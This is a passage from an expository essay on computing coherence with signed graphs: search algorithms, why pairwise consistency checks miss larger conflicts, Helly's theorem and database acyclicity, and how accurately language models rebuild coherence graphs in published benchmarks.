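Thagard and Verbeurgt use this optimisation to explain what people should believe. They divide a set of elements, such as propositions, into accepted ones (A) and rejected ones (R), and score each division by W, the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. A division is most coherent when its W is the highest possible. If every weight is 1, the highest possible W is m − L, so the most coherent divisions are those that break the fewest edges. For the house graph, the highest W is 5 out of 7.

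They also consider how to compare the coherence of splits across graphs of different sizes. The ideal measure would be W divided by the best possible W, but the best possible W is usually unknown. They suggest dividing by the total weight of all the constraints instead, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71, for each of the five best splits of the house graph.

A score alone cannot determine which of the two groups to accept, because swapping them doesn't change which edges are satisfied. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, van Rooij and Wright object that if A and R can be swapped without lowering the score, a believer is as justified in accepting any statement as in rejecting it, which they call absurd.

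The usual answer is to give observations an initial advantage, a principle that Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, calls data priority. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem. In a pure problem, no element has an advantage. In a foundational problem, a favoured set of elements is accepted outright. In a discriminating problem, the favoured elements start with an advantage but can still be rejected if they fit badly with everything else. Every version of the theory that researchers had programmed was discriminating, so an observation could be rejected as a mistake.

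In a graph, data priority amounts to a bonus for accepting each observed proposition. When there are no observations, Huntsman and Thomas suggest accepting the group with greater internal coherence, adjusted for size. If the two groups are {b, c, e} and {a, d}, that would favor the first, which contains two plus edges, over the second, which contains no edges.

Data priority breaks the symmetry between the two groups, but it cannot repair a bad set of constraints. Take the earlier case in which a, c and e are true and b and d are false, and suppose that someone has observed the first three. Now fix a, c and e as accepted and let the program decide about b and d:

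| Verdict on b and d | Edges broken |
|---|---|
| reject both | 4 |
| accept b, reject d | 2 |
| reject b, accept d | 3 |
| accept both | 3 |

The program accepts b, which contradicts an observation, because b's plus edges to c and e outweigh its single minus edge to a. Giving all the minus edges more weight doesn't change this, because the correct verdict, rejecting both b and d, also breaks a minus edge, the one between them. On the compatibility reading, where a plus edge rules nothing out and a minus edge rules out only accepting both ends, the correct verdict is the only one of the four that breaks no edge. If plus edges still require the same verdict at both ends, changing what a minus edge rules out is not enough, and each minus edge must also weigh more than twice as much as a plus edge.

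### Five ways to search

Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five algorithms for finding a coherent division. The exhaustive algorithm tries every possibility and is practical only for small graphs. The incremental algorithm takes the elements in an arbitrary order and puts each where it adds more to W, without revising earlier placements. It is fast, but its result depends heavily on the order. In their example, one of two rival hypotheses explains more of the evidence, but the algorithm accepts the other if it comes first in the list. Thagard and Verbeurgt think the incremental algorithm may describe how people with limited attention and memory reason.

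The connectionist algorithm, which Thagard had used since the 1980s, represents each element as a unit in a neural network. Positive constraints become excitatory links and negative constraints become inhibitory links. Every unit starts with the same small activation, say 0.01. On each cycle, a unit receives its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links. This input pushes the unit's activation towards a maximum of 1 or a minimum of −1, while a decay term pulls it back towards zero. When the activations stop changing, the program accepts the elements with activations above a threshold such as 0. It gives data priority by spreading activation to the observations first.

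Such a network is not guaranteed to settle, or to settle on the best division. But Thagard's program ECHO modelled more than a dozen scientific and legal disputes, some with over 150 propositions, and always settled in fewer than 200 cycles.

The greedy algorithm starts from a random division and repeatedly moves whichever element would raise W the most, until no single move helps. The division it stops at may still be worse than one several moves away. Both this algorithm and the connectionist method can therefore miss the best division, and their output doesn't show whether they have.

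Semidefinite programming, the fifth algorithm, has the strongest guarantee of the fast ones. Michel Goemans and David Williamson devised it for MAX-CUT in 1994. It first gives each point a direction in a space of many dimensions, which turns the task into one a computer can solve efficiently. A random plane through the centre of that space then divides the points into two groups. The expected score is at least 0.878 times the best possible score. For the previous twenty years, the best guarantee had been 0.5, from a technique similar to the incremental algorithm. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the 0.878 guarantee also holds for coherence.

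This is compatible with the finding that nobody can efficiently guarantee an answer within a fixed multiple of L, because the 0.878 guarantee applies to the number of satisfied edges, while L is the smallest possible number of broken ones. If a graph has 100 edges and L = 1, the best split satisfies 99. A split that meets the guarantee satisfies at least about 87, so it could break as many as 13, thirteen times the minimum.

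### Millgram's objection

The philosopher Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991 that computing coherence is intractable, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved him right. Thagard reports that Millgram asked in 2000 whether the approximations that available algorithms produce lead to truth. A guarantee about W doesn't extend to beliefs, because two divisions with almost the same score may accept very different propositions.

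For example, two clusters of ten propositions might have a plus edge between every pair inside each cluster and one plus edge connecting the clusters, for a total of 91 edges. If an observation establishes that the first cluster is to be accepted, the best division accepts all twenty propositions and satisfies all 91 edges. Rejecting the whole second cluster satisfies 90 edges, or 98.9% of the maximum, but gives the wrong verdict on half the propositions. The greedy algorithm can get stuck there, because accepting any single proposition from the second cluster would break nine edges and repair at most one.

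Part of the reply is empirical. Thagard and Verbeurgt ran the greedy, connectionist and semidefinite algorithms on existing models of explanation and decision, and got equivalent results except in how the algorithms handled ties. If near-optimal answers were usually very different from optimal ones, methods that search so differently should have disagreed more often. The evidence is limited, though, because researchers built these networks by hand, often from episodes in the history of science whose outcome they already knew. The objection matters most for real disputes with two nearly equal sides.

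Thagard's 2006 article offers a second defence, which relies less on any single calculation. He grants that a highly coherent theory can be false. The phlogiston theory, for example, explained burning and rusting well enough to dominate chemistry for most of the eighteenth century. He argues that a theory's approximate truth is supported when it keeps explaining new facts and scientists find deeper mechanisms that explain why it works, as microbiologists did for the germ theory of disease. A rival that scores almost as well today should then fall behind as the evidence grows. This account is plausible for mature sciences, but it gives little help to someone who must assess a fixed list of claims now. Thagard also accepts that most everyday beliefs never gain this kind of deeper explanation.

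van Rooij and Wright raise a related difficulty for coherence as a theory of how people think. If maximising coherence is intractable, people cannot be doing it for every possible set of beliefs. Either the theory is wrong about what they compute, or the problems that people actually face have some special feature that makes them easier, in which case the theory should identify it. Appealing to approximate algorithms does not help, they argue, because an algorithm that sometimes returns a different division is computing something other than maximum coherence.

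Solving a small graph exactly avoids the approximation problem, but the exact answer can still be wrong. For example, the four best splits of Huntsman and Thomas's graph of Dutch cities all separate the true claims about the capital and the parliament, while one near-optimal split puts them together. Huntsman and Thomas call such near-optimal splits "Rashomon" solutions, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and point out that a slight change to the graph can make one of them optimal. Here the near-optimal split is closer to the truth than any of the best ones, so the problem is in the constraints, and a better search would not fix it.

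### The Ising version

When Huntsman and Thomas surveyed the available code, even the most recent versions of Thagard's connectionist programs had gone six years without an update. They credit Maier, van Dongen and Borsboom with a replacement, published in 2023, that adapts explanatory coherence to an Ising model.

At a given temperature, an Ising model assigns a probability to every set of verdicts, and the probability falls as the energy rises. At a temperature of 1, each additional broken edge makes a set of verdicts about 7.4 times less likely. In the house graph, the five best splits then have a probability of about 18% each, and the other eleven share the remaining 11%. Reporting these probabilities would reveal the tie, which a single answer hides. Physicists can also add an external field that favours one value of a particular spin, which is a natural way to represent data priority.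 Without a field, each proposition has a probability of exactly one half, because every set of verdicts is as likely as the set with every verdict reversed.

The probabilities still depend on what the signs mean. If a, c and e are again fixed as accepted, the model gives b (the living room is cold) a probability of 88%, although b contradicts a (the living room is hot). The correct verdict, rejecting both b and d, has a probability of 1.4%.

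## Why can every pair be consistent while the whole set is not?

Suppose that someone has three beliefs about when a train will arrive:

- The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- The train does not arrive at 8.
- The train does not arrive at 9.

A person might believe that a train will arrive at 8 or at 9, that it will not arrive at 8, and that it will not arrive at 9. Any two of these beliefs can be true together. The first and second are both true if the train arrives at 9, the first and third if it arrives at 8, and the second and third if it arrives at 10. But no arrival time makes all three true. A judge who compares the beliefs two at a time should give each pair a plus sign, so the signed graph is a triangle with only plus edges.

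This triangle gets a perfect score on every measure in the previous section. It is balanced, its frustration index is 0, and accepting all three propositions satisfies all three edges. A better judge or solver would not help, because the judge's answers are all correct and the solver has found the best possible division. The graph does not show the inconsistency because a plus sign records that some possibility remains, but not which one. "At 8 or at 9" and "not at 8" are compatible only because the train might arrive at 9, which the third belief rules out.

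### Two belief sets with the same graph

Some cleverer calculation on the signs might seem able to detect the problem, but a short argument rules this out. Write p for "the train arrives at 8" and q for "the train arrives at 9", and compare two belief sets:

| Belief set | Signs of the three pairs | Can all three be true? |
|---|---|---|
| p or q, not p, not q | plus, plus, plus | no |
| p or q, not p, q | plus, plus, plus | yes, if the train arrives at 9 |

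The two sets have the same graph, but only one is jointly satisfiable. Any calculation that uses only the graph must give the same answer for both, so no such calculation can decide in general whether a set of propositions is jointly satisfiable.

On the compatibility reading, a single correct minus edge proves that the whole set is inconsistent. If the graph has no minus edges, the set may still be inconsistent.

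More detailed labels would separate these two sets, because "at 9" entails "at 8 or at 9" and "not at 9" does not. However, other examples defeat every possible label for pairs. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a paper about teams of AI agents that each see part of a shared project, uses three claims of the form A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cal each voted yes or no, and that someone believes:

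- Ann and Bob voted the same way.
- Bob and Cal voted the same way.
- Ann and Cal voted differently.

These claims cannot all be true, but they can if we change "differently" to "the same way" in the last one. With either wording, any two of the claims are logically independent. Both can be true, both can be false, or either can be true without the other, and each of these four outcomes occurs in two of the eight possible combinations of votes. Even a judge who reported how often each pair of claims is true together would give the same report for the consistent set and the inconsistent one.

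### Minimal inconsistent sets

A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. The three beliefs about the train are an example. If we add "the train is blue", the set of four is still inconsistent but no longer minimal, because removing the belief about colour leaves the other three inconsistent.

Every finite inconsistent set contains at least one minimal inconsistent set. If we go through the propositions in turn and delete each one whose removal leaves the rest inconsistent, the propositions that remain form a minimal set. On the compatibility reading, a correct minus edge marks a minimal inconsistent set of size two, provided that each proposition could be true by itself. The graph shows every conflict of that size but no larger ones. Pairwise checks are therefore enough for a collection of propositions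 exactly when none of its minimal inconsistent sets has more than two members.

Researchers in other fields have studied the same condition. For a family of sets with no common point, *Bounding Helly numbers via Betti numbers* (2013) defines the Helly number as the size of the largest subfamily that has no common point but whose smaller parts all do. If we represent each proposition by the set of situations in which it is true, this is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. In the study of group decisions, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) says that a list of propositions has the "median property" if every inconsistent subset contains an inconsistent subset of at most two propositions.

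Group decisions also show how easily larger conflicts arise. Suppose that three judges vote on p, on q, and on whether both are true:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true. Checking pairs will never detect this kind of failure, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who accepted both propositions. If every member is consistent, those two propositions must be consistent too. Three majorities need not share a member, so three propositions that the majority accepts can be jointly inconsistent. If the list of propositions has the median property, pairwise consistency guarantees that the whole set is consistent, so the majority's verdicts cannot conflict.

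### No group size is safe

A judge who checked groups of three as well as pairs would catch the conflict about the train. But whatever the limit on group size, the judge would still miss some larger conflicts.

Suppose ten people sit in a circle after a yes/no vote. For each pair of neighbours, someone claims either that they voted the same way or that they voted differently. If we go round the circle from one person, the vote stays the same at each "same way" claim and switches at each "differently" claim, and it has to match the starting vote when we return to that person. The ten claims are therefore consistent exactly when the number of "differently" claims is even.

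Now suppose there is only one "differently". The ten claims are inconsistent, but any nine of them can be true together. Leaving out one claim turns the circle into a line, so we can choose a vote for the person at one end and work out the others in order. The ten claims are therefore a minimal inconsistent set, and a judge who checked every group of up to nine would find no inconsistency. Similarly, any check limited to groups of k claims would miss the inconsistency in a circle of k + 1 people, and Heng proves a general version of this result. The work of checking also grows quickly with group size. Thirty claims contain 30,045,015 groups of ten, and a judge who checked them all could still miss a conflict among eleven claims.

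*Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) finds the same structure in a longer version of the liar paradox. In a sequence of n statements, each is "the next statement is true", except the last, which is "the first statement is false". If each statement is written as an equation, any n − 1 of the equations can be satisfied together, but all n cannot.

He and colleagues point out that such a ring is sensitive to mistakes, because changing any one claim from "same" to "different", or back, reverses the correct answer for the whole set. Suppose a judge reads each of 50 claims correctly with probability 99%, makes errors independently, and then reasons perfectly. The judge's verdict is right only if the number of misread claims is even, which happens about 68% of the time.

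He and colleagues also give a construction in which the conflict has nothing to do with going round a loop. Take N guests and N − 1 rooms, where N is at least 3, and suppose that every guest sleeps in one of the rooms. For each pair of guests, include the claim that they have different rooms. That makes N(N − 1)/2 claims. With three guests and two rooms, the claims are:

- Guest 1 and guest 2 have different rooms.
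- Guest 2 and guest 3 have different rooms.
- Guest 1 and guest 3 have different rooms.

If guests 1 and 3 are in the front room and guest 2 is in the back room, then guests 1 and 2 are in different rooms, and so are guests 2 and 3. Those two claims can therefore be true together, and by symmetry so can any other two. But all three claims cannot be true together, because with only two rooms, at least two of the three guests must share.

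The same argument works for every larger N. Any two claims can be true together, even if the guests use only two rooms, but the full set would require N rooms. The full set is minimally inconsistent, because if we drop the claim about any one pair of guests, those two can share a room and everyone else can have a room alone, which uses exactly N − 1 rooms. With ten guests and nine rooms there are 45 claims, and any 44 of them can be true together.

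Beliefs about ordinary subjects can also produce very large conflicts. Someone might believe that some ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery will win, but also believe of each ticket that it will lose. These 1,001 beliefs form a minimal inconsistent set. Philosophers use this case to question whether rational beliefs must be consistent.

### Are balanced regions safe for reasoning?

Some researchers have proposed using the structure of a belief graph to find regions where ordinary logic can be trusted. Nikooroo (2025), in *Toward a Graph-Theoretic Model of Belief*, calls a group of beliefs locally coherent if every edge among them represents support or qualification rather than contradiction. The beliefs about the train meet this definition if we treat their plus signs as support. Nikooroo presents coherence as a property of the graph's structure, separate from truth, so meeting the definition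 is not meant to show that the beliefs can all be true.

*Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones* (Nikooroo and Engel, 2025) makes the stronger claim that classical inference is safe within a "reasoning zone", a balanced part of the graph in which every belief has a confidence above some threshold. A belief's confidence starts from the credibility of its source, rises when other beliefs support it, and falls when they contradict it. To find these zones, the program checks whether regions of high-confidence beliefs are balanced. If a region is not, the program finds a cycle that breaks the balance, removes the belief with the lowest confidence on that cycle, and checks again.

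The train example passes this test if the edges come from a compatibility judge, because all three beliefs can reach the maximum confidence of 1 and a triangle with only plus signs is balanced. But from "at 8 or at 9" and "not at 8", a program reasoning inside the zone could infer "at 9", which contradicts another belief in the zone. A safe zone was supposed to prevent this, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

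A zone can even contain a belief and its negation. Suppose "at 8" and "not at 8" come from equally credible sources, so each has a prior of 1, and the only edge is a contradiction between them. In Nikooroo and Engel's formula, with a mixing parameter of 0.3 and a contradiction penalty of 1, both confidences satisfy x = 0.7 − 0.3x, so x is about 0.54 and both beliefs pass a threshold of 0.5. A single minus edge is always balanced, so the pair counts as a zone. For inference to be safe, the accepted beliefs would also all have to be on the same side and jointly satisfiable.

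Nikooroo and Engel could reply that their edges represent evidential influence, and that "not at 8" is evidence against "at 8 or at 9" even though the two are compatible. Suppose that 8, 9 and 10 are equally likely arrival times, and mark a pair with a minus if learning one proposition makes the other less likely. The probability of "at 8 or at 9" falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when we learn "not at 8", and the same happens with the other two pairs. The triangle therefore has three minus edges and is unbalanced, so the program correctly rejects it.

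But with evidential signs, the balance test also rejects the consistent set in which "at 9" replaces "not at 9". Learning either of the other beliefs raises the probability of "at 9" from 1/3 to 1/2, so its two edges are plus. The edge between "at 8 or at 9" and "not at 8" is still minus, and a triangle with one minus edge is unbalanced. The test therefore accepts both belief sets with compatibility signs and rejects both with evidential signs, so neither kind of sign lets it distinguish the consistent set from the inconsistent one.

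An optional step in Nikooroo and Engel's method does better by adding propositions that follow from a zone's beliefs and discarding the zone if the additions make it unbalanced. For the train, it would add "at 9", whose conflict with "not at 9" creates an unbalanced triangle. This works because the program draws an inference from the propositions' meaning, which the original signs did not contain. Nikooroo and Engel's planned experiments would not reveal the difficulty, since they test whether a program can recover zones planted in artificial graphs. Balance may still be useful for choosing which regions to examine, but each one needs a separate check for joint satisfiability before anyone reasons from it.

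### When pairs are enough

For some kinds of proposition, however, checking every pair is enough. The simplest case is a set in which each proposition either states or denies a single fact, such as "the kitchen is hot", "the bedroom is not hot" and "the lamp is on". If the set never both states and denies the same fact, we can describe a situation where every proposition is true by setting each fact as the set requires.

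The same reasoning covers propositions that join single facts with "and". All five propositions in the earlier house example have this form, if "cold" means "not hot". So on the compatibility reading of that graph, a group of its propositions can all be true exactly when no minus edge joins two of them. An "or" removes this guarantee, because two other beliefs can each rule out one of the options.

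The facts also have to be independent of each other. If everyone knows that the train must arrive at 8, 9 or 10, then "not at 8", "not at 9" and "not at 10" cannot all be true, although any two can. The conflict arises because the background knowledge contains an "or" that links the three simple negations.

With ranges of dates, consistent pairs also guarantee a consistent set, but for a different reason. Suppose three historians date a letter to 1850–1870, 1860–1880 and 1865–1890. Every two ranges overlap, so all three must share at least one moment. The range that starts last overlaps the range that ends first, so the latest start (1865) is no later than the earliest end (1870), and any moment between them lies in every range. The argument works for any finite number of ranges. It does not apply to the train, because it needs unbroken ranges, and "at 8 or at 9" is two separate moments while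 "not at 8" has a gap.

Date ranges are the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly discovered in 1913. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. By the theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets in the family share one. For convex regions on a map, d is 2, so we need to check groups of three, not just pairs. For example, if three lighthouse bearings each place a boat on a different straight line, every two lines may cross without all three meeting at one point. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón survey later variations and applications of the theorem in *Helly's Theorem* (2015).

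*How many settings can a tight Bell inequality require?* (2026) includes a short proof of the theorem, which is easy to follow for a map. Suppose that four convex regions have no common point but any three of them do. For each region, we mark a point that the other three share. Either one of the four points lies in the triangle formed by the others, or they form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. In both cases, we can divide the points into two groups so that the shapes they span meet at some point z. Each region contains the three points marked for the other regions, so it contains all of at least one group. Because the region is convex, it also contains z. So z lies in all four regions, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out larger minimal conflicts.

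### Views that overlap like a tree

Database researchers encountered a similar problem when they stored related information in separate tables. Suppose three clerks are organising a talk. One lists the possible pairs of speaker and day, another the pairs of day and room, and the third the pairs of room and projector. We want to know whether any complete plan fits all three lists.

Here "pairwise consistent" has a stricter meaning than in a signed graph. *Directed Cycles in Belief Networks* (2013) defines two tables as pairwise consistent if they allow exactly the same options for everything they both cover. The clerks who deal with days must list the same days, and those who deal with rooms must list the same rooms. A collection of tables is globally consistent if one large table, with a column for every subject, produces each smaller table when we keep only that table's columns.

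Pairwise agreement guarantees global consistency exactly when the tables can be arranged as a tree in which all the tables that cover any given subject are connected. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis discuss this condition in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983). The clerks' tables form a chain, which is a simple tree, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) uses a chain of the same shape as an example. We can start with any combination of speaker and day in the first list. The next clerk lists the same days, so that list must include a room for the chosen day, and the last list must include a projector for that room. No later choice affects the speaker or the day, so we never have to change an earlier choice.

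When the overlaps form a loop, this procedure can fail. The computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman gives an example with three subjects, A, B and C, in which each row shows one combination from each table:

| A and B | B and C | C and A |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | B = 1, C = 2 | C = 2, A = 3 |
| A = 3, B = 4 | B = 4, C = 5 | C = 5, A = 6 |
| A = 6, B = 7 | B = 7, C = 8 | C = 8, A = 0 |

Every two tables agree about the subject they share. But if A = 0, then B must be 1, C must be 2, and A must be 3. Starting with A = 3 or A = 6 also leads back to a different value of A, so no combination of values fits all three tables. According to *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020), when tables also record how many times each combination occurs, pairwise consistency still guarantees overall consistency exactly when the tables are connected in a tree.

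The difference between agreement and compatibility matters for belief graphs. The beliefs about the train overlap like a tree, since "at 8 or at 9" shares one fact with "not at 8" and another with "not at 9", yet the three are inconsistent together. This does not contradict the theorem, because the beliefs do not agree in the sense it requires. "At 8 or at 9" leaves open whether the train arrives at 8, while "not at 8" rules out an arrival then.

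We can make the views agree by removing the possibilities that each belief excludes. Comparing "at 8 or at 9" with "not at 8" leaves only an arrival at 9. Comparing that with "not at 9" leaves no possible time, which reveals the conflict. On a tree, comparing neighbouring views is enough if each comparison uses the results of the previous ones. A signed graph keeps only the plus sign from each comparison, so it loses the results that the next comparison needs.

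### Making the facts the points of the graph

A signed graph can give an exact answer if we draw it differently. In the ten-voter example, each point of the belief graph was a claim, such as "Ann and Bob voted the same way", and every edge was a plus. We can instead make each person's vote a point and each claim an edge, with a plus for "the same way" and a minus for "differently". The ten claims then form a ring with one minus edge, so by the balance theorem they are inconsistent.

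In this version, a balanced split is an assignment of votes that makes every claim true, with the yes votes in one group and the no votes in the other. The balance test is exact for any network of such claims because the same-verdict formulas are what the claims mean. "Ann or Bob voted yes" cannot be an edge in this graph because it allows three of the four combinations of their votes, while a plus or a minus allows two.

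Heng compared the balance test with more limited checks on 1,800 cases built from 20 graphs. In 600 of these, one edge on a loop had the wrong sign. Pairwise checks found none of the errors. Checking every loop of up to three edges found 18.3% of them, up to four edges 43.8%, and up to six edges 66.2%. The balance test found all 600. Heng planted these errors, so the percentages depend on the chosen graphs, but they show how slowly a local check improves as it includes larger loops.

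### Four claims that conflict, and a fast way to find out

Pairwise checks can fail even when a fast test of the whole set exists. Consider claims that join two parts with "or", where each part is a fact or its negation. Logicians call these two-literal clauses. With two facts, p and q, we can form four:

- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

There are four ways for p and q to be true or false, and each claim rules out a different one. Any three claims leave one possibility, and all four leave none. Checking every pair and every group of three would therefore miss the conflict. *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (Kullmann and Clewer, 2026) describes a family of rings with k facts and 2k clauses, all of which are needed for the conflict. The four claims above are the case k = 2. With ten facts, the conflict involves 20 clauses, and it keeps growing with k, so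 here too no fixed group size is large enough to catch every conflict.

A computer can still decide in linear time whether any set of these clauses is consistent. It turns each "or" clause into two conditionals, so "at 8 or at 9" becomes "if not at 8, then at 9" and "if not at 9, then at 8". A single fact or negation becomes one conditional, so "not at 8" becomes "if at 8, then not at 8". The set is inconsistent exactly when one chain of conditionals leads from some fact to its negation and another leads back.

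The beliefs about the train produce this chain:

at 8 → not at 8 → at 9 → not at 9 → at 8

If we assume that the train arrives at 8, it follows that it doesn't, and if we assume that it doesn't, it follows that it does. Neither assumption can be true, so the beliefs are inconsistent. If we replace "not at 9" with "at 9", the chain from "not at 8" reaches "at 9" and stops, so this set passes the test. The two belief sets have the same signed graph, but the test distinguishes them because the conditionals preserve what the propositions imply, which the signs leave out.

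This method does not extend to longer clauses. If claims can have three alternatives, such as "at 8, at 9 or at 10", deciding whether a set of them is consistent is NP-hard in general.

### How much a full check costs

When claims can take any form, how much computation a full check takes depends largely on how tightly the claims connect the underlying facts. Treewidth measures this. To find it, we place the facts in overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. The facts in each claim must all appear together in some group, and the groups containing a given fact must be connected in the tree. We choose the arrangement whose largest group is as small as possible, and the treewidth is one less than the size of that group.

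A computer can then work through the tree one group at a time. It lists the combinations of values that satisfy the claims in a group, then passes the remaining options for the shared facts to the next group. The same method exposed the conflict about the train, but here it is applied to groups of facts. With n facts, d possible values for each, and treewidth w, Heng gives the running time as roughly n × dʷ⁺¹. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts, while each additional unit of treewidth multiplies it by d.

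A circle of 100 voters has a treewidth of 2, so we can split it into 98 overlapping groups of three, each containing person 1 and two people who are next to each other. Each group has eight possible combinations of votes, which makes 784 in total, compared with about 10³⁰ for the whole circle. A conflict in this circle may involve all 100 claims, but finding it still takes little computation. By contrast, if every pair of facts in a set of 30 yes/no facts has a claim connecting them, all 30 must be in the same group, which has more than a billion combinations.

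Some kinds of claim can be much easier to check for consistency than their treewidth suggests. Two-literal clauses, for example, have a linear-time test however densely they connect the facts. But Heng cites results showing that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no general method can avoid most of the exponential growth in running time that comes with high treewidth.

These methods also require someone to identify the basic facts and state exactly what each claim implies about them. This is easy for votes and room assignments but much harder for sentences from a news report. For ordinary language, researchers instead look for conflicts by asking a judge about selected groups of claims.

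### How often does this happen in real data?

Constructed examples prove that hidden conflicts are possible, but not that they are common. Heng looked for them in ontology alignments. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, with classes such as "author" and "paper", and an alignment lists pairs of classes, one from each of two ontologies, that supposedly mean the same thing. In an annual evaluation, competing programs align seven ontologies about academic conferences, two at a time.

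If a link means "same as", a chain of links can imply that two classes in one ontology are the same. Class X in one ontology may be linked to a class in a second, which is linked to a class in a third, which is linked back to class Y in the first. If the first ontology lists X and Y as separate classes, at least one link is probably wrong, even though every alignment between two ontologies looks fine by itself.

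Heng examined 45 complete networks of alignments from 2018 to 2024, and 23 of them, including at least one from every year, contained a collision that no pairwise check could detect. In 2025, the networks from five of seven programs had such collisions. Checking every set of three ontologies would have found 78% of them, and finding the rest required checking longer chains. In one typical case, the links merged "Author" with "Author of paper", which the same ontology listed separately.

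A collision suggests an inconsistency but doesn't prove one, because two names in the same ontology could stand for the same thing. Still, collisions do seem to indicate real mistakes. In the 2025 data, 41.7% of the links in these chains were missing from a reference alignment compiled by experts, compared with 27.0% of other links. The reference is incomplete, so some of the missing links may be correct.

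Heng also gave a language model 40 alignment tasks that contained such a conflict. When one agent saw all the candidate links and knew the rules, it left no collisions. When separate agents each saw only one pair of ontologies, their combined results had collisions in 9 of the 40 tasks. A check of the whole network caught all nine, while a pairwise check caught none. Heng selected these tasks for their conflicts, so 9 in 40 does not estimate how often agents create them in ordinary work. The alignment networks also do not show how common hidden conflicts are in everyday beliefs, which are rarely linked by long chains of "same as".

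## How accurately can language models judge the pairs?

Even a judge who judged every pair correctly would miss the conflicts in the last section. Language models can also give a related pair the wrong sign or misjudge which pairs are related. To measure either kind of error, researchers need pairs whose correct signs they already know.

### Starting from the answer

Huntsman and Thomas get such pairs by working backwards. They start with a signed graph, write propositions that fit it, and ask a model to recover the graph from the propositions. The five propositions about a house came from this method, which has five steps:

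1. Cover the edges with cliques, groups in which every two points share an edge. Here {a, b, e}, {b, c, d} and {d, e} cover all seven edges of the house graph.
2. Give each clique a noun: living room, kitchen, bedroom. Two propositions then mention the same room exactly when an edge joins them.
3. For each minus edge in a clique, give one proposition an adjective and the other its opposite. The minus edge ab makes the living room hot in a and cold in b.
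4. If a proposition has no minus edge in a clique, give it a harmless adjective there. This is why the living room is bright in e.
5. Join each proposition's parts with "and".

One pair of opposite adjectives can cover several minus edges if they all meet at one point (a star). If x conflicts with both y and z, then x can be "bright" and y and z "dark". Suppose w also conflicts with z, and every other pair among the four is compatible. Using one pair of adjectives for all three conflicts would make w and x "hot" and y and z "cold", which creates a false conflict between w and y. Huntsman and Thomas therefore split the minus edges into groups and give each group its own pair of adjectives. In this example, w is "hot", x is "bright", y is "dark", and z is "cold and dark".

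The published algorithm has a flaw because it groups minus edges into star forests, which may contain several stars that share no points. If the only minus edges in a clique are wz and xy, they form one star forest, so both get the same adjective. That again makes w hot and y cold, although the edge between them is a plus. Giving every star its own adjective would fix this. If the benchmark's program ever reused an adjective in this way, some of the "correct" signs are wrong, most likely in dense graphs, which have larger cliques.

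### What the scores mean

The benchmark has 76 random graphs with 5 to 23 propositions. Half are sparse, with edges between about 20% of the pairs in the median graph, and half are dense, with a median of about 73%. The models saw templates such as "q_1 is P AND q_2 is !P", where "!" means "not", rather than everyday sentences. The prompt's rules included leaving out the edge between any two propositions with no variable in common. A short program could follow these rules perfectly, so the benchmark tests careful rule-following more than an understanding of ordinary language.

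Huntsman and Thomas score each attempt with micro F1. If this counts all three labels (plus, minus and no edge), as their description implies, it equals the share of pairs that the model labels correctly. In a second version of the task, they attached numbers to the properties, such as "0.619\*P", and told the models to read anything below 0.5 as "not P". "High uncertainty" in this table means that the numbers were close to 0.5:

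| Model | Sparse | Dense | Sparse, high uncertainty | Dense, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The sparse scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that returned no edges would score about 0.80 on the median sparse graph, where about 80% of the pairs have no edge. GPT-4o scored slightly lower, about 0.77, on the sparse graphs with numbers. On a dense graph of 23 propositions, which has 253 pairs, a score of 0.69 would mean about 78 wrong labels. In Huntsman and Thomas's analysis, density explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as the differences among all nine models they tested.

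The updated version of *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) reports that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini rebuild half of the sparse graphs perfectly. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do much better on sentences this regular.

### The *Vincennes* ratings

The USS *Vincennes* case uses real sentences, but its pairs have no established correct ratings. ChatGPT 4 received an extract from the official investigation as background and rated each of Thagard's 36 pairs ten times. Huntsman and Thomas then compared each pair's median rating with Thagard's sign. Because Thagard had already chosen the pairs, the test did not show whether the model could tell which propositions were related.

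Huntsman and Thomas based the word "superhuman" on the four largest disagreements. Two of these arose because Thagard used minus signs differently. The third concerned the claims that the aircraft "intended to attack" and that it was not responding to verbal warnings. ChatGPT pointed out that technical failures or misunderstandings could explain the silence. Those explanations weaken the silence as evidence of an attack, but both claims can still be true. ChatGPT had a better point about the fourth pair, which combined the claim that the aircraft was an airliner with the claim that nobody had detected electronic emissions from it. Airliners normally emit navigation and communication signals.

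In all four cases, Huntsman and Thomas decided for themselves which rating was more reasonable, using what they call "introspection and common sense". The comparison would be more convincing if independent raters judged a random sample of the pairs without knowing which ratings came from the model.

### Famous arguments and computer networks

Huntsman checked the graphs of four famous arguments mainly by asking whether their best splits made sense. One rough check is whether a split separates the speakers:

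| Argument | Propositions on their speaker's side |
|---|---|
| *Inherit the Wind* | 14 of 14 |
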